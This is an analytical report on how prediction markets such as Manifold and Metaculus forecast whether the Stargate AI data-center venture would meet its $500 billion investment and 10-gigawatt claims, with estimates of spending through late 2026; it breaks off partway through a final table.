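# Forecasts of Whether the Stargate Data-Center Venture Would Meet Its Claims

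## What Stargate's backers claimed and how forecasting sites work

Stargate is a venture to build data centers for artificial intelligence in the United States. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and the Japanese investment group SoftBank announced it on January 21, 2025, with the cloud-computing company Oracle and the Emirati investment fund MGX as fellow funders. Their headline figure was $500 billion over four years, and users of forecasting sites soon began estimating the odds that the money would appear. The backers made several slightly different promises, so judging those odds requires knowing exactly what they promised.

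### The claims of January 2025

OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025) describes Stargate as a new company that "intends to invest $500 billion over the next four years" in infrastructure for OpenAI. It would "begin deploying $100 billion immediately" and create hundreds of thousands of American jobs. The initial equity funders, which put in money for a share of the ownership, were SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and MGX. SoftBank took financial responsibility and OpenAI operational responsibility, with SoftBank's chief executive, Masayoshi Son, as chairman. The announcement doesn't divide the $500 billion among the four funders, and the partners were still finalizing "definitive agreements" at the time.

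Trump and Son gave other versions of the figure at the White House the same day. In *Remarks on Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure Development and an Exchange With Reporters*, Trump (2025) said it would be "$500 billion at least" and promised over 100,000 jobs "almost immediately". Son spoke of "a goal" of $500 billion within four years, "within your term", which for Trump ends on January 20, 2029. CBS News' headline, *Trump announces up to $500 billion in private sector AI infrastructure investment* (2025), presented Trump's minimum as a maximum.

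These claims differ. Spending $450 billion by January 2029 would make Trump's version false and miss Son's goal, but it would fit "up to $500 billion." OpenAI's "intends" is also hard to test, since a company can sincerely intend to invest a sum and then fail to. Anyone who wants to bet on the sentence has to read it as a prediction that the money will be spent by January 2029.

The backers gave a start date for deploying the $100 billion but no end date. Deployed money is money someone has spent on land, buildings, power equipment and chips, while committed money is money someone has promised in a contract or announcement but not yet paid. "Begin deploying" refers to deployed money, but taken literally it means only that spending would start, and construction in Texas was already under way. Most listeners probably took it to mean that the full $100 billion would be spent within months.

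SoftBank's promises could also be counted twice. Son said he had promised Trump $100 billion the month before, had been urged to go to $200 billion, and was now back with $500 billion, as if the new number replaced the old one. A few minutes later, Trump told reporters that Stargate was in addition to the earlier pledge.

Larry Ellison, Oracle's chairman, made the day's only physical claim when he said that ten buildings of half a million square feet each were under construction. He said that number would "expand to 20", with further locations beyond the first one in Abilene, Texas. It is unclear whether all 20 were planned for Abilene. Sherwood News' *Rising ambitions and skyrocketing costs* later described the buildings as 10 sites growing to 20, which would be a far bigger project than the one Ellison described.

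### From "invest" to "secure"

The wording of the claim changed in two steps by September. The first came on July 22, when OpenAI's *Stargate advances with 4.5 GW partnership with Oracle* (2025) announced an agreement for 4.5 gigawatts (GW) of additional capacity and described January's announcement as a "commitment" to "invest $500 billion into 10 gigawatts of AI infrastructure". The January text had stated only an intention to invest and gave no gigawatt figure. Stargate had also started as a company, but OpenAI now used the name for its "overarching AI infrastructure platform", which included data-center partnerships with Oracle, SoftBank and the cloud firm CoreWeave. This broader definition makes $500 billion easier to reach, because spending by firms outside the original four can count toward it.

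On September 23, OpenAI (2025), Oracle and SoftBank announced five more sites: Shackelford County and Milam County in Texas, Doña Ana County in New Mexico, Lordstown in Ohio, and a Midwestern site that turned out to be in Wisconsin. With Abilene and the CoreWeave projects, these sites brought Stargate to "nearly 7 gigawatts of planned capacity" and more than $400 billion of investment over the next three years. The partners saw a clear path to "securing the full $500 billion, 10-gigawatt commitment" by the end of 2025, ahead of schedule.

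But the January schedule was for investing $500 billion, which means paying it out, and a company can secure a commitment by signing for it years before the last payment. OpenAI valued the Oracle agreement at more than $300 billion over five years, a period that runs to the middle of 2030, well past the four-year deadline. The whole sum can count as "secured" from the day of signing, but if the spending ran evenly from July 2025, only about $210 billion of it would be "deployed" before January 2029. Signed plans can also shrink or lapse, and the wording allowed for less capacity: the Oracle deal was for "up to" 4.5 GW, and the two SoftBank sites "can scale to" 1.5 GW. Oracle's three new sites and a possible expansion near Abilene come to over 5.5 GW, and SoftBank's two sites would bring that to 7 GW without the original Abilene campus, so the "nearly 7" figure presumably leaves out some of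 the possible capacity.

The partners also kept their older promise in the September text, saying they planned to "complete and surpass our initial commitment to invest $500 billion". But "ahead of schedule" compares the date of signing with a deadline for spending.

Reporters varied in how accurately they repeated the new verb. Axios' *OpenAI announces five new sites for Stargate data center project* (2025) describes the firm as ahead of schedule to "lock in" its commitment, which is roughly accurate. Goldman (2025), in Fortune's *OpenAI plans to build 5 giant U.S. ‘Stargate’ datacenters*, wrote that the partners promised to "reach" a 10-gigawatt, $500 billion target by the end of 2025. A reader could take that to mean that 10 GW of data centers would be working within fourteen weeks, but the Abilene complex, which Goldman had just toured, was half complete. SoftBank (2025) added a line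 to its own copy of the announcement calling Stargate "no longer a bold idea", followed by the usual notice that forward-looking statements carry risks.

The promised number of jobs stayed about the same, but it is hard to define precisely. OpenAI estimated in July that the 4.5 GW with Oracle would create over 100,000 jobs, including permanent operations staff, short-term construction workers, and indirect jobs in manufacturing and local services. In September the partners expected over 25,000 onsite jobs from the Oracle sites and the Abilene expansion, and tens of thousands more elsewhere. Far fewer of the jobs are permanent. For the Doña Ana site, Goldman cites a county presentation that lists 800 permanent jobs and 2,500 construction jobs over three years.

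Put in a form that someone could check, the main claims come to this:

| Claim | Made | Deadline | What would meet it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invest $500 billion in US AI infrastructure | January 2025 | January 2029 | $500 billion of deployed money |
| Begin deploying $100 billion | January 2025 | "Immediately" | Strictly, any first spending; loosely, $100 billion spent early |
| Create hundreds of thousands of US jobs | January 2025 | None | A job count, once someone decides whether temporary and indirect jobs belong in it |
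| 10 buildings, growing to 20 | January 2025 | None | Finished buildings, at Abilene or more widely |
| Over $400 billion of investment | September 2025 | September 2028 | Deployed money across all Stargate projects |
| Secure $500 billion and 10 GW | September 2025 | End of 2025 | Signed agreements |

### Two ways to count a gigawatt

A gigawatt is 1,000 megawatts (MW), nearly enough to power a million homes by Goldman's comparison. A data center's capacity in gigawatts can refer to either IT power or facility power. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI data centers through satellite images and permits, defines IT power as the power available to servers, network equipment and storage. Facility power also includes cooling, lighting and electrical losses. Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates facility power by multiplying IT power by a ratio called peak PUE (power usage effectiveness), normally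 1.2 for giants such as Google and Amazon and 1.4 for other operators. One of the group's snapshots of Abilene lists 206 MW of IT power and 288 MW of facility power.

OpenAI did not specify whether its 10 GW refers to facility power or IT power. If it means facility power, then at a ratio of 1.4 the servers and their networks get about 7.1 GW. If it means IT power, the sites need about 14 GW. Epoch AI puts each Abilene building at about 147 MW of facility power. At that size, Ellison's ten buildings would draw roughly 1.5 GW and twenty would draw a little under 3 GW, while reaching 10 GW of facility power would take about 68.

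The choice of power measure also changes the estimated cost. Epoch AI's cost model gives $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power and typically $30 billion per gigawatt of facility power, including chips, so 10 GW would cost about $380 billion or $300 billion, respectively. Actual costs vary widely with chip prices, local labor and tax deals, but on these estimates the backers could build all 10 GW and still spend at least $120 billion less than $500 billion. The spending and capacity parts of the "$500 billion, 10-gigawatt commitment" therefore need separate tests.

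### How Manifold and Metaculus arrive at a probability

Manifold is a prediction market, a site where people trade shares that pay out if an event happens. Traders use mana, a play currency they can't exchange for cash, and any user can write a question. On a yes-or-no question, each correct share pays one mana, written M1, so traders can read the price of a YES share as a probability. When YES shares trade at M0.75, Manifold shows a 75% chance. Suppose YES shares in a question about the $500 billion cost M0.30. A trader who thinks the chance is 45% expects to gain M0.15 per share, so they buy. Buying raises the price, and the trader has no reason to continue once it reaches M0.45. Anyone who thinks the new price is too high can buy NO shares, which lowers it.

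Manifold users often trade against a program. Manifold fills an order first from limit orders, which are other users' standing offers to trade at a set price, and then from an automated market maker, which always quotes a price and raises it as people buy. How far an order moves the price depends on how much mana is available to fill it at that moment, not on how much people have traded before. In the example in Manifold's *Does a market's liquidity increase as more people trade?*, people have already traded M100,000, but they still hold their shares, so those shares cannot absorb the next order. One person's bet can therefore move the price sharply even on a busy question, which is a reason for some caution about the price on any single day.

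The person who writes a Manifold question also settles it, or "resolves" it, as the site calls it. Under Manifold's moderation rules, moderators correct a result that everyone agrees is wrong but let a defensible reading stand, even a poor one. The author of a question that runs to 2029 may have left the site by then. If so, and the outcome is unclear, three moderators must all agree on a reading. If they don't, they cancel the question and the traders get their mana back.

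Metaculus has no trading, and its *Less Noise, More Truth* stresses that it is not a prediction market. Members enter a probability and can revise it at any time. The site publishes the median, with recent forecasts given more weight, as the Community Prediction. In an example from Metaculus, three people forecast 80%, 60% and 20%, so the median is 60%. If the person who forecast 60% withdraws, it drops to 50%. A single member with extreme views therefore has little effect, whereas on Manifold the same person could move the price a long way with enough mana. Only the site's administrators resolve questions. They can also declare a question Ambiguous if nobody can establish the facts, or Annulled if an assumption behind it no longer holds.

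Both sites settle questions by their resolution criteria, the written rules for deciding the outcome. Metaculus likens these criteria to a legal contract, and they can differ from the question's title. A Manifold question from before the venture existed, *In 2024, will OpenAI/Microsoft confirm plans to build a supercomputer*, had a rumored $100 billion machine in its title, but its criteria required only a confirmed plan for any AI data-center project with a confirmed cost above $20 billion. Longer criteria don't always prevent this mismatch. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Ambiguity in prediction market resolution is harmful* argued that the more precisely an author tries to define the criteria, the more likely they are to drift from the question people care about.

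The criteria for a Stargate question have to specify whether signed contracts count or only deployed money, and whose spending to include. OpenAI turned Stargate from a company into a platform while some questions were already open, so question writers had to decide whose spending still counted. Manifold's *Guidance for running a market* expects them to clarify a question when events overtake its original wording. Metaculus also warns that a question leans toward No if proving the event happened would take substantial research. That may well apply to Stargate, because its spending is spread across the private contracts of several companies.

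The Brier score measures how far off a forecast was once the question has resolved. It is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, with 1 for yes and 0 for no, and lower is better. For example, Manifold traders put the chance of the $500 billion arriving at about 27% in January 2025. If the money arrives, a 27% forecast scores (1 − 0.27)², or 0.53. If it doesn't, the forecast scores 0.27², or 0.07. A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way. Metaculus ranks its members by a different rule, the log score, which Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* defines using the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what actually happened. It penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily. Under either rule, a single result is weak evidence of skill, since an event with a true chance of 27% still happens about one time in four. Averages over many questions are better evidence. Metaculus'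 Community Prediction had an average Brier score of 0.108 on questions that resolved in 2021.

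## What forecasters said, and the case for high and low odds

Manifold's traders were betting on a project called Stargate before SoftBank had any public part in it. In 2024 the technology news site The Information reported that Microsoft and OpenAI were planning a $100 billion supercomputer called Stargate. It would be the last of five building phases and could launch as soon as 2028. A Manifold user then asked whether either company would confirm such a plan by the end of the year.

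### The 2024 question

In mid-December 2024 Manifold showed a 10% chance, with 100 traders. Some users had given higher odds earlier. One bought M1 of YES shares at 58%, and another suggested 70% because an ordinary expansion of Microsoft's cloud might cost more than the $20 billion the criteria required. That user based the cost estimate on the 340,000 H100 chips Meta had on order, taking $3 billion for the chips, doubling it to include the rest of the servers, then tripling the result to include the data center. That comes to $18 billion, just short of the threshold, but it prices the chips at under $9,000 each, far below what Nvidia charged. Another user said 30% because "100bn is still too much."

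Neither company confirmed a plan in time, and the question resolved NO on January 1, 2025. A 10% forecast therefore gets a Brier score of 0.01, which is close to perfect, while a 58% forecast would have scored 0.34.

The White House announcement came three weeks later and would almost certainly have met the criteria. Manifold accepted any major AI data-center project officially named "Stargate", and OpenAI called its venture The Stargate Project, so the name was enough. A project could also qualify by its cost. That case is slightly less clear, because an intention to invest $500 billion is not a confirmed cost, but even the first $100 billion was five times the threshold. The criteria accepted a publicly stated plan confirmed by OpenAI alone, which weakens the objection that the rumor concerned a Microsoft supercomputer, whereas the new venture was a series of sites with SoftBank responsible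 for the money.

So the traders were right about the date, but we can't infer from their score what they thought of the project. Some may have believed the rumor was false, while others may have believed it was true but expected nobody to confirm it by December. The $500 billion question has the same weakness. The backers would miss its deadline whether they reached the full sum in the middle of 2029 or gave up in 2026.

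### The 27% forecast

The main forecast comes second-hand, from a reader's comment on a transcript of the White House event. Soon after the announcement, the reader wrote that Manifold traders "typically" gave a 27% chance that the $500 billion would be deployed in four years. The comment doesn't include the question's criteria or the number of traders. "Typically" could mean that the price was moving, or that the commenter had looked at several questions. "Deployed" suggests that signed contracts would not count, but this is the commenter's word, and the criteria may have been looser.

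The commenter also mentioned a second market, on how much money the backers would deploy, and called it more interesting. It probably was, because a 27% chance of reaching $500 billion is compatible with a most likely total of $400 billion or of $40 billion, and both totals would count as a No on a yes-or-no question. A reader of *Stargate AI-1*, by the blogger thezvi, found it hard to imagine anyone checking the books in 2049 and jeering that Stargate had attracted only $300 billion, though that total would also count as a No.

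Metaculus appears to have no question that names Stargate. One of its closest is *What will the highest percentage of overall compute capacity* (2025), about the largest share of computing capacity that any one organization will hold on January 1, 2028. Its 85 forecasters put it at 25.4%. But that organization could easily be Google, whatever happens to Stargate, so this forecast can't be used to check the 27%.

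There was a rival forecast in the discussion under the transcript. One participant, who doubted that the funding was there, still gave a 40% chance that the published numbers were true and 45% that they were mostly bluster. If we read that 40% as a forecast of the same event, the scores compare like this:

| Forecast | Brier score if the $500 billion is deployed in time | Brier score if it isn't |
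|---|---|---|
| 27% (Manifold) | 0.53 | 0.07 |
| 40% (the participant) | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| 50% (a coin flip) | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The forecast closer to an event's true chance gets a better Brier score on average. If the true chance is *p*, a forecast of *q* has an expected score of *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)², where lower is better, and only the second term depends on the forecast. The 27% forecast was therefore better than the 40% one if the true chance in January 2025 was below 33.5%, the midpoint between them.

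### Did the backers have the money?

The public argument began within hours. Elon Musk, who was suing OpenAI and runs a competitor, xAI, wrote, "They don't actually have the money," and added that SoftBank had "well under $10B secured". SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied, "Wrong, as you surely know". Altman also invited Musk to visit the Texas site but gave no figure of his own.

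Even if Musk was right about the secured money, his claim may have been a poor guide to what SoftBank could afford. Fortune (2025) put SoftBank's cash at $30 billion, and a company can hold that much without having set aside even $10 billion for one project. Fortune also noted that bad bets had damaged SoftBank's reputation, especially its backing of the office-sharing firm WeWork, which went bankrupt.

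The participant who gave 40% counted more sources of money and concluded that the partners had barely $125 billion available at short notice. The participant included about $78 billion in cash at Microsoft, $32 billion at SoftBank and $12 billion at Oracle, plus the $18 billion OpenAI had raised in its whole history, but left out MGX, which was a funder. Most of the money counted was Microsoft's, and Microsoft was a technology partner in Stargate, not one of its four equity funders. SoftBank and Oracle together had $44 billion, less than a tenth of $500 billion.

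Early reports of the actual contributions were in the same range. SiliconANGLE, citing the Financial Times, reported initial contributions of about $15 billion each from OpenAI and SoftBank. A separate Fortune article (2025) gave $19 billion each. Gizmodo quoted an anonymous source who had told the Financial Times that the backers "haven't figured out the structure, they haven't figured out the financing".

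The announcement's wording gave the doubters some support. "Intends is not a strong word," thezvi wrote, arguing that it suited people who still had to raise the $500 billion and expected that announcing the figure would help them do it.

Not having all the money on the first day isn't necessarily a reason for low odds, because a four-year project doesn't need it all at once. The best argument for high odds was that the backers could borrow and bring in other investors. If OpenAI and SoftBank put in $30 billion to $38 billion, they would need $62 billion to $70 billion from others to reach the first $100 billion. That is about two dollars for each of their own, which seems achievable. To reach $500 billion without adding more themselves, they would need 12 to 16 dollars from others for each of their own, which few lenders would accept. The higher figure therefore depended on the partners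 repeatedly raising new capital, which they could do only if investors stayed enthusiastic about OpenAI for years.

Thezvi thought that the companies collectively "absolutely have the money, or at least the ability to get the money", but this included Microsoft and the chipmaker Nvidia, neither of which had promised to fund Stargate. When a CNBC interviewer in Davos asked Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, about Musk's claim, Nadella didn't answer directly and said he was good for his $80 billion. The fuller quotation in NDTV's *"Satya Definitely Does Have Money," Says Elon Musk, Nadella Responds* shows that the $80 billion was for Azure, Microsoft's own cloud service. Musk agreed that Nadella had the money.

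Nadella's figure is more useful as a yardstick. At a constant $80 billion a year, Microsoft would spend $320 billion in four years, and thezvi was willing to bet that it would spend more than $500 billion in five, which would take growth of about 11% a year. By that measure, Stargate's target was large but not absurd. However, the comparison makes the target look easier to reach than it was, because Microsoft could fund its spending from an enormous existing business and was spending worldwide. Fortune (2025) reported that more than half of the $80 billion would go to projects in the United States, which could mean as little as about $40 billion a year. Stargate needed an average of $125 billion a year, all of it in the United States.

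Altman's invitation to Texas pointed to the believers' most solid evidence, that builders were already at work. Patel, Knuhtsen and colleagues work at SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks chips and data centers, and had written about the first phases at Abilene four months before publishing *OpenAI Stargate Joint Venture Demystified* (2025). In it they judged Musk and Altman "both right to some extent", because in their view SoftBank had nowhere near enough money but the construction was real. They considered only the first phase certain, and it made up only part of the $100 billion.

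The ten buildings that Ellison described would cost roughly $45 billion with their chips, assuming about 1.5 GW of facility power and Epoch AI's typical $30 billion per gigawatt. The construction visible at Abilene was therefore evidence of a start on only about 9% of the $500 billion.

Some doubters complained that the Texas project predated the announcement, and that Stargate was largely a new name for plans OpenAI already had with Microsoft. This is a fair objection to Trump taking credit for it, but it has little to do with the odds. Money that OpenAI's partners would have spent anyway still counts as deployed, and existing plans are more likely to go ahead than plans made up for an announcement.

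Thezvi also argued that Trump's support mattered, because developers need permission to build as well as money and customers. Trump had already signed orders to ease environmental review for power plants and transmission lines. As for customers, thezvi quoted Yusuf Mahmood, who considered $500 billion by 2029 consistent with Epoch AI's earlier estimates of how far AI training could grow by 2030.

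Given what people knew in January 2025, the first tens of billions looked very likely and the full sum looked doubtful, so a forecast below 50% was reasonable. Whether the forecast should have been 27% or 40% is harder to say, because the doubters mostly described how much cash the partners had that month, while the bet was about how much they could raise over the next four years.

### Why a four-year play-money price is weak evidence

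A trader who thinks a four-year price is wrong has little incentive to correct it. When Manifold showed 27%, someone who believed the chance was 15% could pay M0.73 for a NO share they valued at M0.85, an expected gain of 16%. But if they held it until January 2029, they would gain only about 4% a year, and they might make as much in a week by betting on the news. Someone who believed the chance was 45% would have a better reason to trade, since they would expect to turn M0.27 into M0.45, a gain of about 14% a year. Long waits therefore tend to keep the prices of unlikely events too high, and 27% may have been higher than many traders' own estimates.

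Play money makes this worse because nobody loses savings by being wrong about Stargate, so few people will read SoftBank's accounts closely. Manifold's prices have also tended to lean toward Yes. Around 2024 its average Brier score was 0.168, worse than Metaculus's 0.111, although the sites had different questions and many of Manifold's were about its users' personal lives.

Some of this criticism has a good answer. Traders can sell before 2029, as soon as other people come round to their view, and Manifold has at times lent mana to users who had theirs tied up in long bets. The site also has a public record. According to a standard notice on its market *U.S. Congress approves funding for Manhattan Project-style AI initiative*, Manifold's forecasts are on average within 4 percentage points of the true probability. Nobody can observe the true probability of a single event, so this presumably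 means that between 26% and 34% of events priced at 30% happen. Musk and Altman had no comparable record, and each had a business interest in being believed.

But Manifold launched only around the end of 2021. When its traders bet on the $500 billion question, no question on the site had yet run for four years, so its good average came entirely from shorter questions. The 27% is better treated as a rough summary of what interested amateurs thought that week than as a measurement accurate to a few points.

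Vague criteria can distort a price further, because traders bet on how the market's author will rule. This seems to have happened with Manifold's *Will the Chinese government announce a equivalent AI project to Stargate* (2025). The Chinese government had to publicly announce a project of the same order of magnitude as Stargate in cost or planned capacity. The author expected the decision to be somewhat subjective and promised not to trade.

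Two days after the White House event, the author answered questions by clarifying that private funding was acceptable if the government made the announcement, that the project had to be a single "moonshot", and that $50 billion would be enough. That same month AleksandarK, in *The Empire Strikes Back*, compared Stargate to a Chinese plan worth one trillion yuan, or about $138 billion. The Chinese plan was well above the $50 billion threshold, but it was an "AI Industry Development Action Plan" and so probably not a single project.

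The harder case was a cluster of data centers in the city of Wuhu, where, according to OODAloop, 15 companies had invested a total of $37 billion. A trader asked whether it qualified. The author replied in October that $37 billion was close to the limit and might eventually pass, then added that a project must at least be within an order of magnitude of Stargate's $500 billion. Manifold's automatic summary of that remark gave a range of $5 billion to $500 billion. The lower figure looks like a mistake, because one order of magnitude below $500 billion is $50 billion. The Wuhu cluster was too small under the January rule, possibly acceptable under the author's October reply, and well within the range given in the summary.

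The chance on Manifold was 33% in the spring of 2025, with 15 traders. It was 26% on October 13, the day of the last amendments, and back up to 31% by December 14, with 21 traders. The price of an event with a deadline normally falls as the deadline approaches and nothing happens. With 17 days left, a price of 31% probably reflected guesses about what the author would decide more than it reflected Beijing's plans.

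## How much of the money has been spent

By early December 2026, companies had probably spent between $60 billion and $100 billion on the US sites that OpenAI calls Stargate. Spending the $500 billion evenly over four years would have put the total at about $234 billion by then. The range is wide because OpenAI reported capacity in gigawatts but no dollar total in its main 2026 progress updates, so outsiders must estimate spending from contracts, financing announcements and cost models.

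### Intended, committed, financed and deployed money

Reports about Stargate confuse the money intended, committed, raised and spent, and these sums can differ widely. The partners intended to invest $500 billion, and OpenAI committed to paying Oracle more than $300 billion over five years. Oracle then had to raise cash from investors and lenders for its part of the project, and in June 2026 it planned to raise another $40 billion. Stan (2026) reported in *Oracle spent $55.7B on data centres, plans to raise $40B more* that Oracle spent $55.7 billion on data centers in its 2026 fiscal year, which ended in May. That figure covers all of Oracle's customers.

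Adding these sums would count some money several times. Oracle borrows to buy chips, rents the chips to OpenAI and repays its lenders from the rent, so the same dollar can be counted as committed, financed and deployed.

The $300 billion is also a price for computing services, so it has to cover Oracle's electricity, staff, interest and profit as well as buildings and chips. At Epoch AI's cost per gigawatt, the 4.5 GW in the contract would cost about $135 billion to build and equip if OpenAI meant facility power, or $171 billion if it meant IT power. Oracle could therefore fulfill the whole contract and add only about half of the contract's value to the deployed total.

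### The slow start

The joint company meant to spend the money had trouble from the beginning. In March 2025 Ellison told analysts that he hadn't yet signed any contracts, according to heise online's *OpenAI, Oracle and Meta in the race for the largest gigawatt supercomputers*. That month Bloomberg reported that SoftBank was seeking a $16.5 billion bridge loan to cover Stargate's costs until longer-term financing arrived. In May it reported that SoftBank's "immediate" $100 billion had not yet materialized. Sherwood News, which summarized both reports, attributed investors' nervousness to the turmoil over tariffs and the success of R1, a model from the Chinese firm DeepSeek.

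In June Oracle's chief executive, Safra Catz, told investors that the venture was "not formed yet", as The Information reported. Siegler's *'Stargate' Gazing* quotes a July report in The Wall Street Journal that the new company had "yet to complete a single deal for a data center" six months after the White House event. The Journal also reported that the company had cut its near-term plans to building one small site by the end of the year, probably in Ohio. Son and Altman disagreed about where to build, especially about how much to use land tied to SB Energy, a SoftBank-backed developer.

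OpenAI replied with its July announcement of 4.5 GW of capacity with Oracle, saying it now expected to exceed its original commitment. About SoftBank, it said only that the two companies were "moving quickly on site assessments", which Siegler thought supported the Journal's story. Bloomberg added that SoftBank wasn't financing any of the new Oracle capacity. The Journal and OpenAI were both right, because the Journal was describing the joint company and OpenAI its own deals. At about the same time, Haddon judged in *Can Stargate actually spend $500 billion in 4 years?* that the partners had spent only a fraction of the pledge.

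In August, SoftBank's finance chief, Yoshimitsu Goto, acknowledged the delays and attributed them to long negotiations and decisions about locations. A month later, OpenAI executives told the Reuters reporters Seetharaman and Wang that the Stargate name, already broadened in July, now covered almost all of the company's work on chips and data centers.

By February 2026, the joint company had no staff and was developing no data centers, according to The Information's sources, cited in The Decoder's *Stargate's $500 billion AI infrastructure project reportedly stalls over unresolved disputes*. OpenAI had meanwhile tried to build its own sites, but lenders didn't want to back billion-dollar projects by a company with heavy losses. Some executives had discussed turning Stargate into a separate entity that would build data centers and lease them back to OpenAI, as Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI couldn't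 finance its data centers* recounts, but nothing came of it.

OpenAI made separate deals with Oracle and SoftBank. It shares the cost of delays and overruns with Oracle. Under a compromise for the Milam County site, SB Energy would own and develop the campus, while OpenAI controlled the design and signed a long lease.

### Signed contracts and new financing

OpenAI aimed to secure $500 billion and 10 GW by the end of 2025, but didn't say it had done so. In January 2026, OpenAI's *Stargate Community* described the program as "well beyond halfway" to 10 GW in planned capacity and gave 2029 as the target date. The Information's figure for the end of 2025 was about 7.5 GW, according to Chen's *Stargate delays push OpenAI to seek cloud compute alternatives*.

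OpenAI announced at the end of April that it had passed 10 GW, with more than 3 GW added in the previous 90 days. Its *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026) describes this as ahead of schedule, which is true of the 2029 date, but OpenAI was four months late by the target it had set in September. The 10 GW also counts signed contracts, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Meets Key AI Computing Capacity Goal Ahead of Schedule* (2026). The Decoder's *OpenAI says it hit its 10 gigawatt compute goal* reports that two of the newest gigawatts came from Amazon, which had no part in the original venture. OpenAI gave no matching figure for the $500 billion.

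OpenAI's contract with Oracle averages $60 billion a year, while OpenAI expected about $13 billion of revenue in 2025. Altman conceded in September 2025 that the company hadn't settled how to finance its computing (Advisor Perspectives, *OpenAI expands Stargate*, 2025). OpenAI had not yet borrowed any money for it at that point.

Oracle has since done much of the fundraising. It sold $20 billion of new shares in the summer of 2026 and raised a final $20 billion in November, which it planned to split equally between shares and debt (Scott 2026, *Oracle (NYSE: ORCL) Moves To Silence Funding Doubts*). On November 20 Oracle said that it had "secured all the funding we need" for the OpenAI contract and that any media reports to the contrary would be wrong. It didn't identify the reports it had in mind (Dina 2026, *Oracle says its OpenAI contract is fully funded after its $20bn raise*).

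The statement is good evidence that Oracle can keep building, but it doesn't mean Oracle already has all the money. Its plan also relies on credit from suppliers and on customers paying in advance or bringing their own hardware. If OpenAI is one of those customers, Oracle's funding still depends partly on OpenAI's. Oracle doesn't expect positive free cash flow, the cash left over after investment, until the second half of its 2028 fiscal year.

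SoftBank's side began with much smaller amounts. In January 2026, SoftBank and OpenAI invested $1 billion in SB Energy, which also got $800 million from the investment firm Ares, and OpenAI signed a 1.2 GW lease with the company (OpenAI, 2026). In July, SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia could reportedly backstop $250B loan for new OpenAI data center campus* (2026) relayed reports of talks on a loan for a 10 GW SB Energy campus in Ohio. The $250 billion would cover OpenAI's lease and some construction, and chips could take the total above $500 billion, as much as the whole of Stargate.

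OpenAI signed a 20-year lease for SB Energy's 10-gigawatt campus in August. Nvidia guaranteed the first 4.25 GW and reportedly agreed to pay up to $105 billion if OpenAI walked away and SB Energy had to sell at a loss, according to Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy*. A guarantee makes lenders more willing to lend, but Nvidia pays only if something goes wrong.

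Little of this campus will exist by January 2029. The first 800 MW should open in 2028, and construction will run through 2032. At Epoch AI's rate, 800 MW of IT power would cost about $30 billion. A planned $33 billion power plant could add to that, depending on how early SB Energy pays for it.

### What Epoch AI's cost estimates measure

The closest thing to a public spending figure is in Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, which estimates the site's capital cost at $31.2 billion as of November 1, 2026. Epoch AI infers this from the site's IT power, at about $38 million per MW, of which $26 million is for servers and networking and $12 million is for construction. It applies the same rate whatever the chips or the date, so its estimates rise in proportion to power, from $3.9 billion for 103 MW in September 2025 to $15.6 billion for 412 MW in May 2026 and $31.2 billion for 824 MW in November.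 The estimates are useful for comparing sites, but they aren't based on actual bills.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* gives an older rate of $44 billion per gigawatt. Most of the difference between that rate and the newer one comes from the unit rather than from a lower cost estimate. The older rate is per gigawatt of server power, and Epoch AI allows 1.14 watts of IT power for every watt of server power, so the older rate is equivalent to $38.6 billion per gigawatt of IT power.

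The method also leaves out unfinished work. Epoch AI's figures represent the capital needed to fund a data center when it starts operating, which may differ from what the owner has paid by then. In late July 2026, four more buildings at Abilene had roofs, but the estimate stayed at $15.6 billion because Epoch AI couldn't confirm that any of them was running. The estimate rose to $23.4 billion in September, when Oracle told investors it had delivered six of the eight buildings.

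The last $7.8 billion depends on the assumption that the final two buildings opened by November 1. That date may be slightly early, since Oracle still called the campus "nearly complete" on November 20. A later opening would probably make little difference to the spending, because most of the cost comes before a building opens.

Reported construction costs suggest that $31.2 billion is too low. Epoch AI's rate implies $9.9 billion for construction at Abilene, but Sherwood News reported about $12 billion, excluding chips. Lockwood's notes describe the first phase as a 206 MW, $3.4 billion development, which is nearly 40% more than Epoch AI's construction rate implies.

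On-site power may explain part of the gap. Epoch AI's breakdown of a typical site assumes that all electricity comes from the grid, but Crusoe, the developer at Abilene, also built a gas plant there. According to Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*, Crusoe's chief executive has put the cost of its data centers at $19.2 billion per gigawatt, including gas plants. Adding servers at Epoch AI's rate brings Abilene's total cost to $37 billion if the chief executive meant gigawatts of IT power, or $44 billion if he meant facility power.

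### Whose money counts

By December 6, 2026, 684 of the 1,461 days between the announcement and its deadline had passed, or 46.8%. That share of $500 billion is $234 billion. Actual spending is below that, by an amount that depends on whose spending is included.

On the strictest reading, only money spent by the joint company counts, because that company made the original pledge. It has no staff and no sites, so it has presumably spent almost nothing. The partners' later deals don't count on this reading because they run through Oracle, SB Energy and other developers.

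A looser reading includes every US site that OpenAI has developed under the Stargate name with Oracle or SoftBank. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) lists seven. Abilene accounts for $31 billion to $44 billion. The other six were under construction in April but had no working capacity. Together they are planned to reach at most 8.4 GW of facility power. Constructing their buildings would cost about $80 billion at Epoch AI's rate and $161 billion at Crusoe's. Most of these projects are about a third of the way from their start to planned completion in late 2028. If builders have paid a third of the construction cost, they have spent $27 billion to $54 billion, which brings the total with Abilene to roughly $60 billion to $100 billion.

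The assumption of a third could easily be wrong, and the sum leaves out any chips Oracle has already bought for the next sites. Still, it is fairly safe to conclude that spending is below an even pace. If builders had already paid for every building at all six sites, the total would be $111 billion to $205 billion.

The broadest reading counts everything that Oracle, SoftBank and the developers have built for OpenAI, under any name. Oracle doesn't report OpenAI's share separately, but a generous estimate can include all of Oracle's data-center spending. At the 2026 fiscal year's pace, Oracle would have spent about $84 billion from June 2025 to November 2026. Adding the developers' buildings at the seven sites brings the total to between $120 billion and $160 billion. This total includes work for Oracle's other customers, but it leaves out any increase in Oracle's pace of spending since May.

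| What counts | Deployed by early December 2026 (rough estimate) | Share of the $234 billion even pace |
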